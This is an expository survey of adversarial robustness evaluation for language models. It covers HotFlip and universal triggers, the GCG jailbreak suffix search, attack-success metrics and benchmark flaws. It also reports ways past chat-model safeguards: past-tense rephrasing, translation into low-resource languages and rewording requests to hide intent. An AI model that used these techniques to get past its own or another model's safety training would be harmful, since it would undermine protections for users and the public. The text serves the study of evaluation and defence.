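# Data-free and transfer attacks in robustness evaluation of language models

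## Adversarial inputs, attackers and the basic measurements

A language model's robustness is its ability to keep working as intended when someone chooses an input to make it fail. Such an input is called an adversarial input. Researchers usually measure robustness by attacking a model on the items in a fixed dataset and counting the failures. People who attack a deployed model, however, can send any text they like, rarely have the data its developers used, and often cannot see its weights (the numbers set during training). Two kinds of attack fit those conditions. A data-free attack needs no real examples of the task, though it may still need the model's weights or outputs, or a list of goals. In a transfer attack, someone constructs an input on one model and uses it unchanged on another.

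### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model's first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. For example, *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) describes a sentiment model in which every word is a vector with *d* coordinates, and training adjusts those vectors along with the rest of the network.

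A loss function turns the model's output into a single number, which is lower the more closely the output matches a chosen target. The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding is a vector that gives, for each coordinate, the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to change the text.

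### Two kinds of failure

A text classifier assigns each input one label from a short list, and an attack succeeds when it makes the classifier choose the wrong label. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) describe a news classifier that labelled a sentence about the hundredth birthday of the township of Soweto "World" with 57% confidence. After they changed one letter of the word "mood", it labelled the sentence "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. The new label counts as an error because a human reader would still choose "World". The US standards institute NIST (2025) includes this condition in its definition of an adversarial example, which must stay similar to the original sample but change the prediction.

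It is hard to swap whole words in a text without changing its meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, they could fool a sentiment classifier on 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. A trigger avoids this problem because it is a short token sequence that the attacker adds to the input, leaving the original text unchanged. It is universal if the same sequence works on many inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews, and a classifier's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. They excluded sentiment words from the search for triggers because a word like "amazing" in front of a negative review gives the classifier a legitimate reason to change its answer.

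With a chat model there is no correct label to preserve. The attacker has a goal that the model should refuse, and wants a prompt that gets it fulfilled anyway, which researchers call a jailbreak. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the task as

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True},$$

where *G* is the harmful goal, *P* the prompt, and 𝒯* the set of all token sequences of any length. The judge is a model, a rule or a person that decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. Nothing here requires *P* to resemble an earlier text. For the same reason Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, have the judge compare the response with the original harmful request and ignore the prompt that the attacker sent, whose wording may no longer show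 the intent. Benchmarks therefore list goals, or behaviours, and leave the prompts to the attack.

Six datasets recur in this literature, three for classifiers and three for chat models:

- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank of Socher and colleagues, holds 11,855 sentences from film reviews with human ratings of sentiment. Attack papers mostly use the two-label version, positive or negative, which is also the one in *GLUE*, the test suite of Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018).
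- SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, holds 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers received an image caption as the premise and, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes, wrote hypotheses for three labels: entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction and neutral.
- MRPC, from Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, holds 5,801 pairs of sentences with a yes-or-no label for paraphrase. About 68% are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answers yes already looks fairly accurate.
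- AdvBench, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, has 500 harmful strings that the attacker must make a model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions that the attacker must make it follow.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. Attackers and defenders may tune on 100 of them and must leave the other 410 for the test.
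- JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues, pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, which expose a model that refuses anything with a suspicious keyword in it.

The three chat lists overlap. Chao and colleagues took 18% of their harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and an earlier competition, so similar results on all three are weaker confirmation than similar results on independent lists would be.

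### What the attacker can see

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. Evaluators make this strong assumption to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

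Work on chat models uses "white-box" more narrowly. Xu and colleagues use it to mean access to the weights, gradients and architecture, and they assume that no attacker has the training data. The narrower usage suits this subject better because an attacker can have access to a model's weights without having its data, or the reverse. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) built triggers for classifiers from a trained model without any real examples of the task, so their attack is data-free but still requires access to the model's internals. Conversely, anyone can download SST without having access to the internals of a company's sentiment service.

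The term "black-box" also covers different kinds of attacker. One sends a prompt, reads the refusal, rewrites the prompt and repeats this for as many rounds as the budget allows. Another, the query-free attacker, sends nothing to the target until the attack is ready. The target's operator therefore has no failed attempts to notice, but the attacker learns nothing from the target while preparing. Xu and colleagues' table of attacks has one column for access and another for whether the method needs repeated feedback from the target.

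An attacker who does not query the target model can develop the attack on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect or train. The surrogate is called the source, and the model that receives the attack is the target. Wallace and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on SNLI. They searched for triggers using the gradients of two classifiers and kept a third, with a different kind of embedding, out of the search. Adding the single word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis cut the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. Universal triggers suit transfer attacks especially well because, once someone has found one, other people can apply it without a surrogate or any knowledge of machine learning.

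How to interpret a failed attack also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks transferred from undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against a defended model, and they call for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs or behaviours on which the attack succeeds. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* and a target model *f*, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

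$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big).$$

The method *g* supplies *N* test prompts, *x*₁ to *x*_N. The model generates *T* tokens in response to each, and the judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score averages these results over the benchmark's behaviours.

The choice of judge and the number of generated tokens, *T*, can both change the result substantially. The first judges were lists of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of about thirty strings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Later work mostly uses language models as judges, which also make errors. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with phrase-matching judges, changing *T* could shift the ASR by up to 30%. Earlier papers had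 not agreed on a value for *T*, and Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512.

Even with a perfect judge, the ASR can credit an attack with harm that the model would have produced anyway. Suppose a chat model complies with 12 of 100 harmful requests when the user simply asks, and with 15 of the same 100 when the user adds a trigger. The ASR is 15%. Now take a model that complies with none of the 100 unattacked and with 15 under attack. Its ASR is also 15%, yet the trigger has added fifteen percentage points here and only three in the other case. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, therefore report a difference:

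$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}}\big).$$

Real baselines can be far from zero. Meade and colleagues measured seven models on five sets of harmful requests without any attack. Llama2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, never complied. Vicuna-7B, an open model trained to imitate ChatGPT, complied with 8% of the AdvBench sample and 35% of another set, so the baseline depends on the list of requests as well as on the model. Subtracting the baseline can change how two models compare. One attack that Zou and colleagues prepared on Vicuna models reached an ASR of 34.3% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. Without an attack, the two models had complied with 1.8% and 8.0% of the requests, so the attack added 32.5 points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 on GPT-4.

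| Model | ASR without attack | ASR with attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, weak refusals | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| Worked example, strict refusals | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
| GPT-3.5 (Zou and colleagues) | 1.8% | 34.3% | 32.5 points |
| GPT-4 (Zou and colleagues) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 26.5 points |

The difference measures the attack's effect, but someone deciding whether to release the model still needs the plain ASR, since a model that complies with a third of harmful requests is unsafe even if no trigger makes it worse. The difference is also a net figure. In the first worked example, the trigger might have made the model comply with three more requests, or with ten more while refusing seven it had previously complied with, and only a request-by-request comparison would distinguish these cases. Setting negative values to zero hides triggers that make a model refuse more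 often. It also means that if a useless trigger raises the count on some models and lowers it on others, the average over models is still above zero.

The same subtraction applies to classifiers. Under the "zoning tapping fiennes" attack, the sentiment model misclassified 70.9% of positive reviews, but it misclassified 13.8% without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for 57.1 percentage points.

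### Searching for tokens with gradients

Adversarial inputs are harder to search for in text than in images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that the gradient indicates, but tokens are discrete, so the attacker has to replace one vocabulary entry with another. With a trigger of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, trying every one-token swap in a single round would take 600,000 runs of the model.

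Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced most of those runs with an estimate. If a token has embedding *e* and the attacker considers a substitute with embedding *e′*, then, to a first approximation, the loss changes by

$$(e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient, and scoring each candidate then only requires multiplying two short vectors. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for swaps that raise the loss on the correct label. Wallace and colleagues defined the loss to be low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, so they looked for the most negative score.

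Suppose the current token has embedding *e* = (1, 0), the gradient there is (2, −1), and the search aims to lower the loss. There are three possible substitutes, with embeddings (0, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 1). For (0, 0), the step from *e* is (−1, 0), and the score is −1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = −2. For (1, 2), the step is (0, 2), and the score is also −2. For (0, 1), the step is (−1, 1), and the score is −3, so the search tries (0, 1) first.

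But it should check the true loss at (0, 1) before accepting that point. The formula is a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when a token swap moves the input far across a curved loss surface. Suppose the true loss at a point (*x*, *y*) is *x*² − *y* + 2*y*², which has gradient (2, −1) at (1, 0).

| Substitute | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | −2 | +6 |
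| (0, 1) | −3 | 0 |

The swap the gradient ranks highest achieves nothing, (1, 2) does damage, and (0, 0) is the best swap available. Practical methods therefore use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then run the model on each one to get its exact loss. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) did this one trigger position at a time. It used triggers to draw good answers out of a model rather than to attack it, and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model of the period, reached 91.4% on the two-label SST task with no further training. The same search can be run with a right or wrong target answer.

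### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues adapted this search to chat models in 2023 and named the result Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the harmful request as it stands and adds a suffix, and the search may change only the tokens of that suffix. What remained was to choose a loss. Making one particular harmful answer likely would be too narrow, since a request has many acceptable answers and each request would need its own. Aiming only at an agreeable first word would be too loose, because a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless also gets an agreeable first word. Zou and colleagues settled on an opening phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. If *x*₁…*x*ₙ is the whole input and the starred tokens are that opening, the loss is

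$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p\big(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\big),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its response with those *H* tokens. The bet is that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually go on to comply. Since the loss covers only the opening, a low loss does not establish success, and a judge still has to read the response.

In each round, GCG uses the gradient to list promising substitute tokens for every position in the suffix, randomly samples single swaps from those lists, computes the exact loss for each and keeps the best. To make the suffix universal, the search sums the losses over several requests, adding a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. To help the suffix transfer, the search can also sum the losses over several source models.

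GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that it considers all positions in each round, while AutoPrompt considers only one. With the same number of model runs per round, GCG made Vicuna-7B reproduce 88% of a sample of 100 AdvBench strings exactly, against 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. A single suffix optimized on 25 harmful instructions for Llama-2-7B-Chat also worked on 84% of 100 instructions not used in the search. These models are from 2023 and the figures are dated, but the procedure is still a reference point for later work. GCG needs gradients, so an attacker can use it against a model with closed weights only by running it on a surrogate and hoping that the suffix transfers.

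## What a robustness score on a fixed dataset measures

HotFlip starts from an existing news sentence, and GCG starts from a harmful request on a benchmark's list. Both then search for a nearby text that makes the model fail. The score is an average over the starting texts, so it depends on which texts the evaluator picked and how far the attack may depart from them. A real attacker may be free to start from any text and change it without limit.

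### What an attacker may send

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) sorts attackers by who chooses the starting input and what must stay true of it after it is changed. The paper is mainly about image classifiers, but its five categories also apply to text.

| Attacker's options | Starting point | Limit on the input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
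| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The content must survive | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It must look like a real input | Audio that commands a voice assistant without alarming people nearby |
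| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It must carry some payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone attacking a chat model has no reason to make an indistinguishable change, because nobody compares the prompt with an earlier version of it. Content preservation matters to an attacker who wants to get one particular post past a moderation classifier. If any abusive post will do, the attacker only has to deliver a payload, as a spammer does. The input has to look non-suspicious when people will read it too, for instance when an attacker hides instructions for a model in a public web page. An ordinary jailbreak belongs in the last row, because the attacker needs a certain kind of response and can type anything to get it.

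Most research of that period nevertheless gave the attacker a random test image and allowed only a small change, whose norm (a mathematical measure of length) had to stay below a fixed limit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, called this a toy game and explained that researchers play it because it makes labeling easier. Scoring a classifier on an arbitrary input requires knowing the right answer, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the new image must have the same label as the old one, so the evaluator can reuse that label. The limit was meant to preserve the label, not to hide the change from people. Goodfellow would have liked to test classifiers on every possible input, but there was no way to label them all.

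Researchers hoped that defences that succeeded in the toy game would also work elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the best defence then known for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken that defence within its norm limit. They changed only the background pixels, by any amount, so the digit stayed easy to read. The defended model misclassified every image. They also caused errors by drawing a line at a random angle across the image, which took a median of six queries per error.

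With a chat model, the evaluator doesn't need to borrow labels in this way, because a judge can assess the response to any prompt. A benchmark still has to supply the goals, but the evaluator no longer has a technical reason to keep prompts close to the benchmark's wording.

### Empirical and population robust risk

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, give the usual formal account. The robust loss of a model with weights *θ* on an input *x* with output *y* is the worst loss that any allowed change *δ* can cause:

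$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

The set Δ holds the allowed changes, for example all shifts of the token embeddings up to a certain size. If *q* is the distribution that inputs and outputs come from, the population robust risk is the average of this loss over *q*, and the empirical robust risk is the average over the *n* items of a dataset:

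$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big],\qquad R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

The robustness score on a fixed dataset can differ from the population robust risk. For example, let the loss be 1 if some allowed change breaks the model and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 95% of harmful requests in circulation are in the present tense and 5% are in the past tense, and that the attack succeeds on 4% of the present-tense requests and 80% of the past-tense ones. The population robust risk is then 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 80% = 7.8%, but a dataset written entirely in the present tense gives 4%.

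The error here comes from how the requests were chosen, not how few there are. A random sample of 100 requests would estimate the 7.8% with a standard error of about 2.7 points, and a larger sample would do better. Adding ten thousand more requests in the present tense would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the right number. Hu and colleagues are concerned with training, where a model will also do better on the items it was trained on than on new ones. An evaluator can avoid that by testing on fresh items, but those items still have to represent what people send, and AdvBench and HarmBench are not random samples from a population of attacks.

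Both formulas also assume that someone can find the worst change in Δ. In practice, an attack algorithm finds only a fairly bad one, so the measured loss is a lower bound on the true loss and the model looks more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye found to be weaker than first reported.

### Label invariance and output safety

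For a classifier, the formulas express label invariance: the correct answer *y* stays fixed while the input changes, and the model should keep giving it. This only makes sense if the change leaves the meaning alone. Hu and colleagues contrast it with output safety, the requirement that a chat model produce no harmful content whatever prompt it receives. They treat prompts as triggers for a response and do not ask whether a prompt still means what some earlier prompt meant. If *h*(*y*) = 1 marks a harmful response, the distribution that matters becomes

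$$\tilde q(x,y)=q\big(x,y\mid h(y)=1\big),$$

which is natural language restricted to the cases that end in harm. One can sample from it by drawing a harmful response first and then a prompt that would plausibly lead to it.

For a classifier, restricting the attacker to perturbations in the set Δ keeps the meaning of the input intact. Evaluating output safety doesn't require the input to keep its meaning, so an evaluator who still restricts the attacker to Δ does so for convenience.

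Hu and colleagues weight prompts by how naturally they go with a harmful response. They argue that a limited training budget is better spent on likely prompts than on ones that almost nobody would write. That is sensible for training, but even a perfect population average has a weakness as a measure of security, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random. In the example above, an attacker who discovers that the past tense works will use it for every request, and the model will fail 80% of the time rather than 7.8%. Goodfellow points out that an attacker can find a single mistake and send it repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues describe the simplest version, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. The sentiment classifier that Wallace and colleagues attacked already misread 13.8% of positive reviews without any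 trigger, so an attacker free to choose the review would not have needed one.

Replacing the average with the maximum over all possible texts would probably be useless for comparing models, because any imperfect model fails somewhere. Gilmer and colleagues cite a synthetic classification problem on which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model erred on fewer than one in a hundred million random inputs. A strong model differs from a weak one in how hard its failures are to find. In a dissenting passage of the same paper, Goodfellow says that besides the number of errors, it matters whether they are easy to find, whether many models share them and whether they can be repeated at will.

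The average still has some uses, because benign users send something like a random draw of inputs, and an operator has to weigh errors on those inputs against errors under attack. If a share *α* of inputs is adversarial, overall accuracy is (1 − *α*) times the clean accuracy plus *α* times the accuracy under attack. Goodfellow applies this formula to a defence that lowers clean accuracy somewhat on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, and finds the defence worthwhile only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs. This calculation holds only if attackers do not target the weaker model more often and no better attack exists, and Goodfellow doubts both conditions.

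### Does a dataset score overstate robustness?

The case that it does has four premises:

1. The score counts only failures that an attack finds on or near the listed items.
2. A real attacker can send text that is nowhere near them.
3. The model fails more often on some of that text than on the listed items.
4. The attacker can find such text at an acceptable cost.

If all four hold, the model is less robust against that attacker than its score suggests.

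A robustness score on a classifier benchmark covers only the neighbourhood of the listed items, almost by definition. For chat benchmarks, the coverage depends on the attack. GCG changes only the suffix, so a GCG score describes robustness near the listed wording. An attack that rewrites the whole prompt can test wording far from the list, but it still leaves every unlisted goal untested. Under the categories above, anyone with a chat window can send text far from the listed items. Someone who must get one particular post past a filter has to stay close to that post, so a score near fixed items is a reasonable measure for that case.

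Most of the dispute is about whether models do worse on the untested text, which only experiments can settle. Hu and colleagues ran several attacks on two open models that earlier methods had hardened, using the same 100 JailbreakBench behaviours for each attack. GCG succeeded on 3% to 9% of the behaviours, while prompts sampled from a generative model succeeded on 75% to 94%. Since the behaviours were the same, the gap comes from the wording of the prompts. Training on such sampled prompts, which they call distributional adversarial training, narrowed the gap considerably. Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for results like these, in which a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker. GCG uses the model's gradients, and anyone who has the gradients could also send the sampled prompts, so the 3% to 9% cannot measure the hardened models' robustness to an attacker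 with full access.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) had a language model rewrite benchmark requests to remove alarming language while keeping the intent. AdvBench requests, for example, are full of openly criminal phrases that a real attacker would avoid, such as "without getting caught". Across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the average ASR on AdvBench was 3.86% with the original requests and 87.54% with the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, the rewriting raised it from 10.55% to 79.10%. Because the rewriting can also move a request into an invented setting, these figures depend on whether the judge, another language model, was right that the answers would be of practical use in the real world. Even if the judge made many errors, refusal on the original items seems to depend heavily on their vocabulary.

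### Changes of tense and language

Two simpler changes are harder to dismiss because they produce ordinary sentences that nobody has optimised against a model. The first, an example given by Hu and colleagues, is rephrasing a request in the past tense. A model may refuse an elaborate attack string but comply when asked how the same thing was done in the past. The second is translation, which *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) traces to work by Yong and colleagues, who got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into low-resource languages (those with little training text).

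Later work found the same problem. *LSR* (2026) compared refusals of matched harmful prompts in English and four West African languages, and the refusal rate fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that the models it covers still answered harmless requests in these languages, and that their internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This is evidence against the explanation that the models simply did not understand the requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of these models, adding a direction computed from high-resource languages to the activations restored the refusals. The model had represented the harm without refusing, which is consistent with safety training having covered too little of the language.

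Changing the language can also make a model safer. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,235 adversarial tasks about national security and public safety, in English and Korean. Harm scores were consistently lower in Korean, although the researchers had expected Korean settings to weaken the safeguards. This was partly because the role-play and other jailbreak devices wrapped around the requests seem to work less well in translation. When the researchers removed these devices and asked directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models became less safe. These results don't contradict the West African ones, since Korean is not a low-resource language. They do show that text outside the dataset is not uniformly more dangerous, so an evaluator has to check each model and each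 kind of change.

Translation and a change of tense require no gradients, data or expertise. Gilmer and colleagues collected photographs from Twitter in which people had fooled an app that recognises hot dogs, one of them by dressing a dachshund as a hot dog. Other failures take a long search, and an operator can make that search harder by closing accounts after the first suspicious request. The argument is therefore strongest for easy changes of wording that anyone can try, and weaker for rare failures that take thousands of attempts to find.

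### Errors in the other direction

Benchmarks built on real examples can also give the attacker data that a real attacker may lack. Many attacks on classifiers need labelled items from the task, and some published universal triggers were found by searching over such data. A company's customers do not normally have its training or validation set, so a success rate that depends on this data exaggerates the danger from them, while restricting attacks to text near the dataset's examples understates it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Comparison with a data-free attack helps to tell them apart. An attacker who has the data can always ignore it, so if the data-free attack does better, the data-dependent attack used a poor search.

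Invalid samples also make models look worse than they are. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, asked people to check the output of three common kinds of attack on classifiers. Of the samples made by replacing words based on context, only 25.5% were valid, compared with 20.0% for synonyms and 31.5% for typos. In one invalid sample, the attack changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" at the start of a sentence, and the classifier's new label counted as a mistake. Chen and colleagues do not require changes to be imperceptible, since a sentence full of typos is a realistic input. They score the model at several degrees of change and give the mildest degree the most weight, half of the total in their default setting, because mild changes are more often valid. They report both a worst-case score, which credits the model with an item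 only if it withstands every variant, and an average score, which is the share of variants it gets right.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tried to remove bad samples by hand. They applied 14 attack methods to development items from five GLUE tasks, using BERT and RoBERTa models as surrogates, and kept a generated sample only if it also fooled the surrogates it was not made for. At least four of five annotators then had to agree that the original label still held. This process removed about 90% of the samples. According to the breakdown in the paper, 60% to 80% were removed because they did not transfer or changed too many words, and the annotators rejected roughly half to 70% of the rest. The abstract instead attributes the entire loss to changed meanings and confused annotators. On the sentiment task, the selection reduced the average attack success rate from 63%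 to 6%.

The benchmark that remained, AdvGLUE, is clean, but its scores are hard to interpret as attack success rates. ELECTRA, which was not used to make it, scored 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Because the selection kept samples that several models had already failed, the second score measures ELECTRA's performance on shared weaknesses and is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed. The test set is hidden, which keeps models from being trained on it, but it is also static, so it cannot be used to track the weaknesses of newer models. The benchmark omits the grammar task CoLA because it lacks a well-defined automatic attack, and WNLI because it has too little data. It also has no refusal task.

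Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, perturbed the instruction and left the items alone. One altered instruction can spoil the answers to a whole dataset, and 4,788 of them, spread over 13 datasets, imitate the typos and odd phrasings of ordinary users. They measured the relative loss,

$$\mathrm{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{score with the altered instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}},$$

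which averaged about a third for word-level attacks. The attacks searched for these instructions with labelled samples from validation or test sets, going through the data about 100 times for each. That was too expensive on GPT-4, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the instructions they had made for ChatGPT. GPT-4 lost 8% and ChatGPT 18%, but they warn that the difference may only reflect how poorly such instructions transfer. They used no gradient-based attacks and did not try to elicit harm, so the result concerns reliability in the face of careless users.

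### Duplicates, skewed topics and detectable samples

AdvBench contains many near-duplicate instructions, which affect the precision of a score more than its direction. Golchin and Wetter compared the instructions in pairs and found that over 45% were nearly identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% had no near match, against almost 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If a model refuses one of five near-copies, it will probably refuse the other four, so the five provide little more information than one test, and an error estimate that treats them as independent is too small. HarmBench has far fewer duplicates, 16% at the same threshold.

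It is less clear whether AdvBench also covers too few topics. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, found it biased towards hacking, with few examples of other harms. Golchin and Wetter consider the range of topics in such datasets generally adequate. Neither paper gives a count by topic, but Winninger and colleagues describe a practical consequence of the bias. When they used classifiers trained on AdvBench to guide the attack, many of the resulting prompts led models to talk about bombs and then write harmless Python code with "Bomb" as a class name.

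Software can often recognise the perturbed samples used in classifier tests. In *DA³*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) examined the samples that BERT-Attack, a popular word-replacement attack, produced against BERT. On MRPC, the classifier's confidence was below 0.6 for most of these samples but above 0.9 for most original items. The samples also tended to lie further from the training data. Wang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and passes a simple detector, set to raise a false alarm on 1% of the training data. Against RoBERTa on MRPC, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 97.31% to 34.95% when the detector checked confidence. On the grammar task CoLA, the same detector made little difference.

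An operator who runs such a detector is safer than the plain ASR implies, at least until attackers adapt to it. Wang and colleagues tried to evade detection by training a model to produce samples with high confidence and a short distance from the training data. Their attack only partly succeeded. On BERT and the SST sentiment task, the confidence detector still cut its success rate from 77.17% to 54.22%. To measure the distance, the attack also requires the mean and covariance of the training data's embeddings, which an outsider attacking a deployed model would rarely have.

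## Universal triggers found with data and without it

Universal triggers make it easiest to measure how much an attacker loses without task data, because researchers have run almost the same search with thousands of real examples and with none.

### Searching on real examples

Wallace and colleagues looked for the trigger that makes a chosen wrong label as likely as possible, averaged over real inputs:

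$$\underset{t_{adv}}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y,\, f(t_{adv};t))\big].$$

Here *t* is an input from the dataset 𝒯, *ỹ* is the label the attacker wants, and (*t_adv*; *t*) is the input with the trigger in front. For sentiment, the search starts from "the the the". It takes a batch of reviews, such as positive ones, puts the current trigger in front of each and averages the gradient at every trigger position over the batch. HotFlip's linear estimate then ranks the whole vocabulary as replacements for the first word. The search runs the model on the 20 best candidates, keeps the one with the lowest loss and moves on to the next position. After the last position, it starts again with new reviews. Longer triggers do more damage. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word and to 13% with ten.

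The search needs data only to average over reviews. According to Singla and colleagues, it uses 900 real examples for SST, 9,000 for SNLI and 800 for MRPC. Wallace and colleagues built their triggers on each dataset's development split and tested them on its test split, so their attacker has labelled text from the same source as the text being attacked.

One of their experiments already suggested that an attacker might need less data. They wanted a trigger that would make GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, write offensive text after any user input, and they first used tweets to stand in for both the inputs and the outputs. They got similar results using no user inputs and thirty target sentences that they wrote themselves.

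### Class impressions

MINIMAL, the method of Singla and colleagues, replaces the real examples with text generated from the classifier itself. For each class *c*, it first looks for texts that the model assigns to *c* with the greatest possible confidence:

$$CI^{c}=\underset{t}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(c,\, f(t)).$$

Singla and colleagues call the results class impressions. They print this objective as maximising the loss, although they describe it as maximising confidence and their update step lowers the loss. They apply the search described above to a whole text instead of a trigger, starting from a row of "the"s and swapping words until the loss stops falling. Different lengths and starting words yield different impressions, 300 in total for SST, 400 for SNLI and 300 for MRPC. For tasks with two sentences, they generate both sentences this way.

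One impression of a positive film review begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". The impressions for SNLI make no sense to a reader. For example, the premise of one entailment pair begins "gecko robed abroad teetotalers" and the hypothesis begins "civilization va physical supersonic".

In the second stage, MINIMAL searches for a trigger exactly as Wallace and colleagues did, except that the impressions take the place of the dataset:

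$$\underset{t_{adv}}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim CI^{c}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde c,\, f(t_{adv};t))\big],$$

where *c̃* is the wrong class that the attacker wants.

A toy model helps explain why such strange text can replace real reviews. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and labels the text "positive" if the total is above zero. "Captivating" has a weight of 3, "the" has 0, and the most negative word that the trigger may contain has −2. Starting from "the the the", the first stage produces "captivating captivating captivating", with a total of 9. The second stage then puts the −2 word in all three trigger positions, because no other allowed word lowers the total as much. The impression is still labeled positive, with a total of 3, but a real review with a total of 4 falls to −2 and is no longer labeled positive.

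The search found the best trigger without seeing a review because, in this model, a word contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it. Neural networks are not additive in this way, so the method should work on them only where a word's effect depends little on its context.

### Results on three tasks

Singla and colleagues ran both searches on the same models for SST and SNLI. The table gives accuracy on real examples with the most damaging of their listed triggers added. The SNLI figures are for ESIM, a network that compares the two sentences word by word.

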